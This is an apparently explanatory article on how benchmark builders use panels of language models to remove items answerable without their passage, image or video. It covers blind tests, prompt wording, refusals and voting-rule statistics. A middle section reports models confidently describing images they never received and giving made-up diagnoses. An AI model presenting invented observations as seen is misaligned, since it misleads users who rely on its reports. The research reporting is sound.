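# Filtering benchmark questions with several language models to remove those answerable without the context

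## What the filter is meant to show, and where it came from

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to score AI models. Many benchmarks test whether a model can use material supplied with the question, such as a passage, picture or video. Models can often answer without that material. Benchmark builders therefore filter the questions by giving each one to several language models without the material and deleting those the models answer correctly.

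RACE++, a collection of English comprehension questions for Chinese high school students, includes one that asks the student to complete the sentence "Make-A-Wish is a charity to help ...". The options are sick children, serious officers, famous actors and popular singers. The question comes with a passage, but anyone who has heard of the charity can answer without reading it. Most people who have not heard of it can also guess the answer, because a charity is unlikely to be for officers, actors or singers.

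An *item* is a question with its passage, four answer options and answer key. The passage is the item's *context*, which a model is supposed to need to answer the question. The three wrong options are *distractors*. Random guessing among four options gets 25% of items right, which is the *chance level*. In a *blind test*, a model answers without the context, and its *blind accuracy* is the share of items it gets right. The *filter panel* is the set of models whose blind answers determine which items are removed. A *voting rule* turns those answers into decisions, for example by deleting an item when most of the panel gets it right. The items that remain are the *surviving items*.

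*World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) lists the Make-A-Wish item among those its passage-free system answered most confidently. The system, a language model trained on RACE++ with every passage removed, got 57.32% of the test items right, against 85.01% for the same kind of model with the passages. The weakness is in the items, and people can exploit it too. Three graduate students who were given some of the items without passages averaged 92% on the 100 where the system was most certain and 32%, not far above chance, on the 100 where it was least certain.

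### Two kinds of shortcut

A *shortcut* is any way to get the right answer without using the context. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the shortcuts in image and video benchmarks into knowledge-based and statistical ones.

A knowledge-based shortcut relies on what the model learned before it was tested. For example, a model can guess the answer to "How tall is the refrigerator?" because most refrigerators are about the same height. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the image benchmark MMStar, gives a starker example, in which a question comes with a picture but asks for the capital of Nebraska. The model's training data may also have included the test question itself, along with its answer. The MMStar researchers treat this leakage as a separate problem, but a single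 correct answer given without the context doesn't show whether the model used general knowledge or had seen the question before.

A statistical shortcut comes from regularities in the benchmark's questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a video benchmark of spatial reasoning, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, an image benchmark, some questions ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. Wording can also give an answer away. *Neptune* (2024), on long videos, describes items whose right answer is positive in tone while the distractors are negative, a cue that language models can pick up. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) instructs question writers not to ask which city Facebook was launched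 in when only one of the four options is a city.

In practice the two kinds overlap. One RACE++ question is about the name of Mina's sister, and the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Ruling out David takes some knowledge of English names, but that knowledge only helps because the question's writer carelessly included a male name.

Shortcuts of either kind make a score hard to interpret. Suppose shortcuts reveal the answers to 30% of the questions on a four-option benchmark. A model that ignores the context, gets those questions right and guesses on the rest will average 47.5%, which looks like some ability to read or see.

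When the shortcuts are statistical, the margin above chance measures familiarity with the benchmark's patterns and should not be expected to carry over to anything else. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's own templates, and its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. When the shortcut is knowledge, the model is using a real ability, but the score is taken as evidence of a different one. Brown and colleagues also compared versions of one multimodal model (a model that takes images as well as text) built on language models of different sizes. On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images, moving to a larger language model raised the score more than letting the model see the images did, so the MMMU leaderboard mostly measures something other than progress in vision.

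Benchmark builders aim to remove different shortcuts. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist scientists, drops multiple-choice items that GPT-4o and Claude-4-Sonnet both answer correctly, to reduce the risk that agents answer from pre-training knowledge. *EgoMemReason* (2026), a benchmark on long first-person video, rejects items that a model can answer from surface cues in the question and options.

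### History: from baselines to filter panels

The blind test began as a baseline, and at first nobody used it to remove questions. *VQA* (2015) introduced a large set of free-form questions about images and reported the scores of networks that received only part of the input. The best network given only the question scored 50.39% on the open-ended task, and adding the image raised the score to 57.75%. A network can do without the image on a question like "What color is the banana?" because "yellow" is a safe answer.

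Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, measured the answer patterns behind such scores. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". They warned that a model could rely on these patterns and give a false impression of progress in understanding images. To counter this, they added items to the dataset by asking crowd workers to find, for each question, a similar photograph that would change the answer, so that the question alone no longer settled it. The accuracy of a question-only model trained on the original data fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, including some that called for bananas that were not yellow.

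In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reported the same fault in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise, which is the context here) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on the dataset SNLI, where always choosing the most frequent label gives 34.3%. They traced the difference to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Workers tended to use "no" or "nobody" when they had to contradict a premise, and to add a purpose or a cause when they had to write something that was possible but unproven.

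Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six. They also distinguished world knowledge, which they thought might be a justifiable part of understanding language, from learned irregularities in the data. Hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

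Gururangan and colleagues also split the test items into an easy part, which their classifier had got right without the premise, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. The best of three systems that also saw the premise scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of that difference may be ordinary difficulty, since an item that a crude classifier gets right is probably easy in other ways. They were wary of deleting the easy items from a dataset, because removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

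Adversarial filtering, introduced in 2018, made classifiers part of building datasets. SWAG and HellaSwag used it to replace machine-written distractors that were too easy to reject, and AFLite used it to delete items that classifiers predicted too reliably.

These methods all involved training a classifier on data like the benchmark's own. Once language models could answer unfamiliar questions without further training, benchmark builders could prompt one instead. EgoSchema (2023), a benchmark on long first-person video, had a language model guess the answers without the written narration of the video. SEED-Bench (2023) used three models to filter questions about images and videos. In 2024, MMStar used eight models, and MMMU-Pro, a revision of MMMU, used four.

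*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes two example questions that the text-only model Llama-3-70B answered correctly. One shows a cartoon and asks which group gave the Grange its strongest support. The model described the Grange as a late nineteenth-century farmers' organisation and chose Western farmers. The other asks for the five stages of a bacteriophage infection as labelled in a figure. The model replied that it saw no image and picked the option listing the stages in their standard order.

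The change of method also changed what a filter can catch. A ready-made language model has far more general knowledge than a word-counting classifier from 2018, but it has not been trained on the benchmark. Brown and colleagues point out that such a blind test measures what a model can already answer, but not what it could learn from regularities in the test set.

### Context filters and difficulty filters

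MMStar and MMMU-Pro use *context filters*, which withhold the image to test whether a model can answer the question without it. A *difficulty filter* keeps the context and removes the questions that the models answer correctly.

In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) used a difficulty filter to build a benchmark from Korean civil service tests, technical qualification exams, competency tests for public-sector jobs and academic olympiads. They started with 68,214 manually verified items and tested four multimodal models on them in turn, always with the image present. After each model's run, they removed the items it had answered correctly before testing the next model.

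| Filtering model | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision-Instruct | 18,309 | 49,905 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 8,390 | 41,515 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 18,368 | 23,147 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19,681 | 3,466 |

About 5% of the pool survived. Lee and colleagues call the procedure adversarial filtering. In comparing earlier benchmarks, they group MMMU-Pro's panel of models, which saw no images, with panels that saw the complete questions from text-only exams. The label fits both because questions are kept when the models fail to answer them, but a benchmark builder can draw quite different conclusions from the two kinds of filtering.

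Suppose an item shows a pressure gauge and asks for the reading. Nobody can answer it without the picture, but a competent multimodal model can easily answer it with the picture. A context filter keeps this item, while a difficulty filter removes it, although it tests little besides seeing. Another item might ask about an obscure clause of Korean land law and include a picture that adds nothing. If all four models fail it with the picture in view, the difficulty filter keeps it, even though their failure is no evidence about whether the picture matters.

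KMMMU's surviving items seem to be hard at least partly for reasons other than vision. In one item that Lee and colleagues analyse, a large model read the table in the image correctly but answered wrongly because it confused two Korean legal categories of vehicle. They say that the filter selects only for difficulty, and that the items' validity rests on official answer keys and human checking. A difficulty filter supports the claim that a benchmark is hard for models like those used for filtering. It doesn't show whether the items need their images, and KMMMU's pipeline has no blind test to check this.

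### From failed answers to needed context

A context filter relies on the inference that a question needs its context if the models tested fail to answer it without that context. *DR Pixel* (2026), whose questions come from research papers, makes this inference explicitly. Its "modality necessity" filter applies to questions about figures and tables. A text-only solver searches the body text through four rounds of retrieval, and the question passes if the solver fails.

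Such an inference has two gaps, the first being that a model outside the panel may succeed where the panel failed. The SEED-Bench panel consisted of Vicuna-7B, LLaMA-7B and Flan-T5-XXL, and the builders deleted the 5.52% of generated items that all three answered correctly without the image. On the remaining image items, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-7B scored 28.16% and 26.56% blind, close enough to chance to suggest that the images had become necessary. Eight months later, the MMStar researchers tested a much larger text-only model, Qwen1.5-72B, on SEED-Bench's image items, and it scored 40.7% against a chance level of 24.3%. They gave the model two worked examples and used a different scoring method, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But no prompting or scoring method should raise a blind model's score that far above chance on thousands of items that need their images, so many of these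 items did not need them, even though the three small models on the panel had not all answered them correctly.

The other gap is that failure without the context does not prove that all of the context is needed. A blind test removes the whole passage, so it can show at most that something in the passage matters. In Mina's item, for example, a blind reader can rule out David but has to guess among the other three names, so the item might well pass a filter. The passage describes what a group of friends like to wear, but the item depends only on the one sentence that mentions "her sister Emma".

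A further experiment by Liusie and colleagues suggests how little of an item a model may need even when the passage matters. A system trained on RACE++ with only the answer options scored 41.76%. With the passage added but the question still missing, it scored 68.20%, about 26 points higher.

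## Designing the test in which the context is withheld

### What to withhold

A blind test can find shortcuts only in the material still given to the model. Most filters withhold one thing, such as the passage or the picture, but a benchmark builder can withhold more or less, and each version reveals different faults.

| Withheld | What the model still has | Shortcuts it exposes | Shortcuts it misses |
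|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Question and options | General knowledge, implausible distractors, telling wording | Answers a model can find in the passage without the question |
| Image | Question, options and any accompanying text, such as a patient's history | The same, plus answers given away by the accompanying text | Answers that need only one detail of the image |
| Video and transcript | Question and options | General knowledge, telling wording | Answers that someone in the video says aloud |
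| Video but not transcript | Question, options and transcript | The same, plus answers said aloud | Answers visible in a single frame |
| Retrieved documents | Question and options | Facts learned in training, telling wording | Answers that one document out of several gives on its own |
| Question and any other context | Options only | Odd-one-out options, differences in style | Knowledge that only helps a model that has the question |

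The two video versions can give quite different results. Nagrani, Menon and colleagues (2025) ran both in *MINERVA*, on 1,515 five-option questions about videos. With only the question and options, four language models scored between 18.88% and 23.04%, where chance is 20%. When the researchers added a transcript of the speech, GPT-4o rose from 19.60% to 29.17%, and the other three rose by smaller amounts. The low scores without the transcript are partly due to earlier filtering, which removed questions that a very similar set of models agreed on in text-only tests. The transcript still made some questions answerable, which the first version alone would not have revealed.

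*RECON* (Arya, 2026) withheld whole documents. It tests reasoning over case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three models tried all 1,604 questions without the files, and Arya removed the 190 that at least two of them got right. The cases were generated by a program, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand. The right answers must have come from the wording of the questions, the answer options or luck. With real documents, the same test would also detect models that had been trained on them.

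*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares sending no image with sending one fixed square of grey noise or one fixed photograph of a cat. The noise and the cat keep the input in the format the model expects, but the model may object to them. Leaving the image out is simpler and adds nothing misleading.

### Options without a question

Liusie and colleagues had to train their options-only system on RACE++, but Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed in *Artifacts or Abduction* that prompting was enough. They gave four models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) the answer options without the questions from ARC (science questions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (passages to continue). Each prompt included 5 to 25 worked examples in the same format.

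In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model beat the majority baseline of always picking the most common correct letter. The largest margin was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%, about 33 points above the baseline. Only the distractors in HellaSwag are machine-written, so the model may have recognized the right answers by their style. These models are now old, and the larger ones tended to do better, so the results probably understate how well current models can do with the options alone.

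Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations, the first being that the models had memorised the test. They gave the models each question with four copies of the right answer, four blank options, or no options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy exceeded the baseline only once, and by little. This rules out exact memorisation as the main cause but not every kind of leak, because the check would miss a model that had seen the options in a different order.

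Some options might also look right by themselves, so the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true. To compare the results with four-way accuracy, they scored an item 0.25 if the model called every option false, 0 if it called the right answer false but another option true, and otherwise 1 divided by the number of options it called true. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse with single options than with all the options together, so they must have been comparing them. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options.

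Finally, a model might work out the missing question from the options. When the researchers asked the models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to that of the options-only prompt. Accuracy was lower with a random question in 11 of 12 cases. In a sample of ARC items that LLaMA-2 got right this way, 43 of the invented questions were answerable, and 42% of those meant the same as the original. Working out the original question therefore leaves most of the right answers unexplained.

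None of the three explanations is sufficient alone. The last one poses a problem for benchmark builders, because an item with good distractors can still fail an options-only test if its options make it easy to guess what the question is. Such an item is worth reviewing before it is deleted.

### Asking as if the image were there

Benchmark builders who withhold the image can either tell the model that it is missing or leave this out of the prompt. They have commonly told models to guess, but Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that this can hide much of what a model can do without the image.

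They use *mirage* for a response that describes an image the model never received, with no sign of doubt. On 200 questions about non-existent images, the leading models they tested gave such responses more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

The main experiment tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Three benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The prompts were the same in both conditions and did not indicate that anything was missing from the blind version. They addressed the model as an expert, named the benchmark and, for multiple-choice items, required exactly one answer.

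The *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without images as a percentage of its accuracy with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of items correctly without images (877 of 2,000) and 65.5% with them, so its mirage score was 67%. Across the six benchmarks, the four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

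These figures overstate the problem because the score isn't corrected for guessing. Every VQA-RAD question in the study has a yes-or-no answer, so a model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, despite having no shortcut. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options, subtracting the 20% chance level from both accuracies reduces GPT-5.1's share from 67% to 52%, which is still high for a benchmark meant to test the reading of medical images.

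The comparison with guessing used only GPT-5.1, on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. One version of the prompt again did not mention the missing image. The other added that the image was missing and asked for a best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second version on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the first version led to higher accuracy in 23 subjects, the second in 5, and the two tied in 2. If the wording made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur in about one in a thousand experiments.

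The wording of the prompt affects which items a filter removes. Suppose a model can answer 44 items in 100 without the visual context when given the ordinary prompt, but only 38 when told to guess. A filter that uses the guessing prompt will leave at least six items that the model can answer without the context. Developers who later evaluate models on the benchmark will use the ordinary prompt, so they will take correct answers to those items as evidence that a model used the context.

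Asadi and colleagues think that a model told to guess will reason cautiously from what the question states, whereas a model that assumes an image is present also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They describe this as an inference from the scores. Other features of the guessing prompt could also explain the result. It still contained the instruction to answer from the image, so it contradicted itself, and unlike the other prompt, it asked for a written reason. The experiment shows that the wording matters for one model, but not which part of it.

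Naming the benchmark also raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, possibly because the name helped it recall published items. A builder filtering an existing benchmark should therefore include the name if evaluators are likely to include it. The name of an unreleased benchmark is unlikely to help a model recall its questions.

### Where the blind answers may come from

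Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that models produce mirages in two ways. With *textual biases*, the question and options are enough for the model to answer, and it ignores visual information. With *spurious images*, the text does not determine the answer but triggers false visual content inside the model, which then answers as though it had seen a picture.

Their evidence comes mainly from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled a response to an image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed, and as non-mirage-like if the model then replied that it could not answer. They trained simple linear classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of response using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. To stop the classifiers from relying on a question's topic, they trained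 them on pairs of near-identical questions. On VQA-RAD, classifiers reading the models' main internal stream were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would get 50%. For Qwen, they were right only about 57% of the time on MedXpertQA and 58% on MMMU-Pro.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the text alone helps. Their Prior Harnessing Index is the log-probability a model gives the right answer after reading the question, minus the log-probability it gives that answer after reading only "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the questions made the right answer more likely. It averaged −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the questions made the right answer less likely. They hypothesize that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve spurious images, while those on the other two benchmarks are a mix of both kinds, which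 would make them harder to classify. Their labels are rough, and they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

It may seem odd that an imaginary picture could help a model get an answer right. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a possible reason. Training data almost never include a question whose image is missing, so nothing teaches the model what to do in that case. If it fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such questions, then approximately:

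*p*(answer | question, no image) ≈ *p*(answer | question, likeliest image)

A model that isn't shown the image may answer as if it had seen a typical one, and its answer will then be right whenever the real image is typical. Telling the model that the image is missing may stop it from doing this, which would explain some of the fall that Asadi and colleagues observed.

### Shuffling, repeated tries and reasoning

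A model that tends to choose A will get many items right because their answer is A. Asking again with the options in a different order shows whether the model is choosing by content or by position. Reordering also distinguishes models that have memorized the answer itself from those that have memorized only its letter, which will go wrong when the correct option moves.

*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) illustrates why a single correct answer is weak evidence that a question can be answered without its context. Its items come in pairs that share a question but have different images and opposite answers. Without the images, the two prompts are identical, so a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets exactly one item in each pair right. A filter based on one such answer would delete half the benchmark, even though every item requires its image.

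Temperature controls how random a model's replies are. Arya ran every model at temperature 0, which makes replies nearly repeatable. Asadi and colleagues used 1 because OpenAI's interface did not accept 0 for reasoning models. At temperature 1, an item may pass the filter in one run and fail it in the next, so a single run is a poor basis for keeping it.

In Asadi and colleagues' study, reasoning before answering raised accuracy both with and without images, so a filter with reasoning switched off can miss questions that the evaluated models will answer without the image. But at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 sometimes got stuck in a loop when it had no image and ran out of tokens, so the researchers used the medium setting for blind tests. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two settings on the datasets where they compared them.

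A tight output limit can also make a model seem unable to answer a question. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, 2,103 blind replies from Gemma-4-26B reached a 10-token limit without giving an answer, so the researchers generated them again with a limit of 64. A filter that scored the first replies as wrong would have kept those items because of the token limit.

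### Refusals, abstentions and unreadable answers

A model may reasonably refuse to answer when it cannot see the image, but its refusal does not show whether it could have answered the question. Models differ widely in how often they refuse. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) reports that, without images, Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions, while Qwen3-VL-32B refused no questions of either type. If refusals count as wrong answers, filtering with Gemma alone would keep almost all the spatial questions without having tested whether they can be answered without the images.

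Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong when they tested GPT-4o on MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, so its score of 52.3% is a minimum. How non-answers are scored can change a result by several points. When they trained Qwen2-7B on CV-Bench's text, its score without the images rose by 13.1 points, or by 18.4 if they scored the untrained model's non-answers as wrong.

The paired items in *Beyond Correct Answers* give a more extreme case. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65.62 points higher with images than without them, but most of its replies without images were not in the required format and were scored as errors. Valid, consistent answers to those pairs without the images must score exactly 50%, so a gap of more than 50 points can't be due to vision alone.

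Arya instead allowed models to abstain. On single-answer items with six options, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 0.2, and an abstention scored 0, so random guessing scored 0 on average (1/6 − 5/6 × 0.2 = 0). The blind prompt also included an instruction to abstain unless confident. If a reply was still unreadable after up to three retries, Arya recorded it as an abstention, and abstentions did not count towards removing an item. This makes lucky guesses less likely to remove good items, but it also keeps items that the models would have answered correctly if they had been required to answer.

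How often a model abstains depends partly on how the abstention option is worded, and it varies between models. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), which used foggy images instead of missing ones, one small Qwen model abstained on 85% of questions at a visibility of 7.8 metres when the option cited an unclear image, and on 53% when it read "I don't know". In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), some models rarely chose an added "Unknown" option, while others chose it often when the image was badly degraded.

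When computing average scores, researchers sometimes score a non-answer as a guess. Balepur and colleagues awarded 0.25 for an invalid reply, and Nagrani and colleagues substituted a random option. Both are reasonable ways to estimate accuracy, but random substitution would work badly in a filter because it would mark a fifth of unanswered five-option items as answerable by chance. It is better to ask the model again, insisting on a choice, and to treat any remaining refusal as a missing result.

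A program that searches for refusals may also count an answer as a refusal. *Hearsay* (2026) describes medical responses in which the prose stated that there was no image but the diagnosis field still contained a diagnosis. In one condition, 66% of Claude's made-up diagnoses took this form. A filter should score the answer field regardless of the prose.

The blind result is also easier to interpret alongside the result with the context. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 2,579 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, with and without their images. This sorts each model's answers into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. A question that a model gets wrong both times may be too hard for it, so the blind failure is little evidence that the question requires the image. Removing the images lowered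 the proprietary models' scores by 5.7 points on questions for physicians and 39.8 points on those for public health nurses, so an overall average would hide where models can answer without the images.

### A test that another team could repeat

For a multiple-choice image benchmark, a builder could run the blind test as follows:

1. Write down exactly what the model will and will not see. Leave the image out entirely, and keep any caption or case history that evaluated models will receive. Run an options-only version separately.
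2. Use the prompt planned for the final evaluation, word for word, without mentioning that the image is missing. Then repeat the test with a sentence that admits this and asks for a best guess. Flag items that either prompt exposes.
3. Shuffle the options on every try, and save the order. Fix the number of tries and the voting rule before looking at any results.
4. Set reasoning at least as high as the evaluation will, unless the model fails to finish. Rerun any reply that hits the output limit.
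5. Record each reply as right, wrong, refused or unreadable. Ask again after a refusal or an unreadable reply and require one option. If the model still gives none, record the result as missing, not as a failure to answer the item.
6. Run the same models with the image, and report both accuracies and the number of missing results for each model and subject.
7. Publish the prompts, exact model versions, dates, temperature, option orders and raw replies.

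## Choosing the filter models, the number of tries and the voting rule

After the blind test, the benchmark builder has to decide how many right answers it takes to remove an item. Builders have set this number in very different ways, usually with little explanation.

### Six published rules

MMStar, MMMU-Pro, MINERVA and RECON, all described earlier, each use a different filtering rule, and two more video benchmarks use other rules. *V2P-Bench* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has questions about a person or object that an annotator has marked on one frame, for example with an arrow. *EXACT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has videos of someone playing basketball, repairing a bike or practising the violin, and its questions ask which of five comments a coach made about the person's performance.

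| Benchmark | Filter panel | An item is removed when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 8 models | 3 or more models get it right | 22,401 items cut to 11,607 |
| MMMU-Pro | 4 models, 10 tries each | at least 3 models get it right more than 5 times | 1,800 items drawn at random from the rest |
| MINERVA | 4 models | the models reach a "consensus" | 1,515 items in the finished benchmark |
| RECON | 3 models | 2 or more models get it right | 1,604 items cut to 1,414 |
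| EXACT | "a set of state-of-the-art LLMs" | more than 20% of the models get it right | 3,521 items left after a further review by experts |
| V2P-Bench | 2 models, 2 rounds | both rounds give the right answer | 1,747 items cut to 1,653 |

MMStar and EXACT both base their limits on the results expected from guessing. If MMStar's eight models guessed among four options, two would be right on average, so an item is removed when more than two answer it correctly. EXACT has five options, so Yi and colleagues set the limit at 20%. For MINERVA, Nagrani and colleagues instead required agreement among the models, to avoid discarding hard questions that a model had got right by chance.

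Some of the descriptions are too vague for anyone to repeat the filter. "Consensus" could mean all four models or three of them. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether two right answers from either GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5-Pro were enough to remove an item, or whether both models had to succeed. A 20% limit is unclear unless the number of models is given, because one right answer removes an item when there are four models (25%) but not when there are five (exactly 20%).

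### The two mistakes a vote can make

An item is *sound* if it needs its context and *leaking* if a shortcut reveals the answer. A filter can remove a sound item because the models guessed correctly, or keep a leaking item because they missed the shortcut. If the models answer independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each mistake.

Suppose *n* models each have probability *p* of getting an item right blind, and the rule removes the item when at least *k* of them do. Then

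P(removed) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* models out of *n*. For a rule of two out of three and a sound item with four options, *p* is 0.25, and the sum is 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156. The filter will lose about 16% of the sound items. If each model gets a leaking item right with probability 0.80, the sum is 3 × 0.80² × 0.20 + 0.80³ = 0.896, so about 10% of the leaking items will survive.

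Now take a pool of 1,000 four-option items, of which 700 are sound and 300 leak, and a panel of three independent models. The expected numbers are:

| Models that get the item right | Sound items | Leaking items | Share that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 295.3 | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| One | 295.3 | 28.8 | 8.9% |
| Two | 98.4 | 115.2 | 53.9% |
| Three | 10.9 | 153.6 | 93.4% |

Each voting rule draws a line somewhere in this table and keeps what lies above it.

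| Rule: remove the item if | Sound items kept | Leaking items kept | Leaking share of surviving items |
|---|---|---|---|
| any model gets it right | 295 | 2 | 0.8% |
| at least two get it right | 591 | 31 | 5.0% |
| all three get it right | 689 | 146 | 17.5% |

The strictest rule leaves almost no leaking items in the benchmark but removes more than half of the sound ones. The most lenient rule removes only 11 sound items but keeps nearly half of the leaking ones. SEED-Bench used the most lenient rule with three models much weaker than the ones assumed here, so, unsurprisingly, a larger model could later answer many of its image questions without seeing the images.

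By the same formula, if eight independent models each had a 25% chance of guessing an item correctly, MMStar's rule would remove 32% of sound items. In MMStar's starting pool, that would be about 7,200 items. The actual filter removed 10,794, but luck could account for many of these, so the figure is not a count of faulty items. Luck does not explain all the removals, however. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* also counts the items that at least six of the eight models got right. These made up 57.2% of ScienceQA and 46.2% of AI2D, two science benchmarks that supplied part of the pool, whereas guessing would produce only 0.4%.

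RECON's 190 removals also seem too many to be explained by lucky guesses. The benchmark's 392 single-answer items have six options each, and three models guessing independently at random would meet the two-of-three rule on 7.4% of them, about 29 items. The other items require several options, a number, an ordering or a written answer, and most of these are harder to guess.

If the limit is set at the chance level, adding models does not reliably prevent the removal of sound items. For a sound item in EXACT, where each guess is right with probability 0.20, the chance of removal is 59% with four models, 26% with five, 56% with nine and 32% with ten. It jumps because the limit has to be a whole number of models. As the panel grows, the chance of removal settles towards 50%, since about half of all sound items will have slightly more right guesses than average. A builder with a large panel should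 put the limit well above chance, where adding models reduces both kinds of mistake.

### Asking the same model more than once

MMMU-Pro counts a model as able to answer a question only if it is right in more than five of ten tries, and removes the question if at least three of the four models can answer it. If every try were independent, a model guessing on a sound four-option question would pass this test 2% of the time, and at least three of the four models would pass about three times in 100,000. The rule would also remove nearly all leaking questions that each model gets right 80% of the time. Out of the imaginary pool of 1,000, the filter would keep all 700 sound questions and 2 leaking ones.

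But ten answers from one model are not independent. A model that favors one option will keep choosing it, and if that option happens to be right, all ten answers will be right. In the extreme case, where a model always repeats itself, ten tries give no more information than one. The same filter would then keep 664 sound and 54 leaking items, so 7.5% of the remaining items would leak. Real models fall between independence and complete repetition, depending on their temperature and on whether the options are reshuffled between tries.

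Repeated tries therefore remove the luck that comes from random sampling, but not the chance that a model's usual answer happens to match the answer key. Only using different models or presenting the items differently can help with the second problem. V2P-Bench's two rounds at a temperature of 0.2 probably added little, because most answers will be the same both times at such a low temperature.

MMMU-Pro's requirement of more than five right answers also leaves in questions with weaker shortcuts. Suppose a hint in the wording raises a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 25% to 50%. In ten independent tries, the model will get more than five right 38% of the time, and at least three of four such models will do so only 15% of the time. About 85% of these questions would survive the filter, although a model answering without the image would score twice the chance level on them.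 Yue and colleagues report that text-only models could still answer some questions after the filter, so they added more answer options.

A builder could lower the threshold to four right answers out of ten. A model that guesses independently on each try would reach it on 22% of sound items, and a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would reach it on 83% of weakly leaking items. If items are removed only when at least three of four models reach the threshold, about 4% of sound items would be lost. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how many weakly leaking items there are.

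### Why the panel does badly on the items it leaves

Benchmark builders often retest the filter models on the remaining questions, again without the context, and report that the models now score no better than chance. This is mostly because the filter removed the questions those models had answered correctly.

In the earlier imaginary pool, the two-of-three rule keeps an item only if at most one panel model answers it correctly. A given panel model is therefore right on a surviving item only when the other two are wrong. This happens on 98 of the 591 surviving sound items and about 10 of the 31 surviving leaking items, so the model scores 108 out of 622, or 17%, which is well below chance. A fourth model, equally able and independent of the others, gets 25% of the sound items and 80% of the leaking ones right, for a score of 28%, which is above chance.

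A builder who looked only at the panel's score would see hardly any difference between this benchmark and a much worse one. If the filter started with 300 sound and 700 leaking items instead, the same rule would leave a benchmark in which 22% of the remaining items leak. The panel member's score would rise only to 20%, still below chance, while the fourth model would score 37%.

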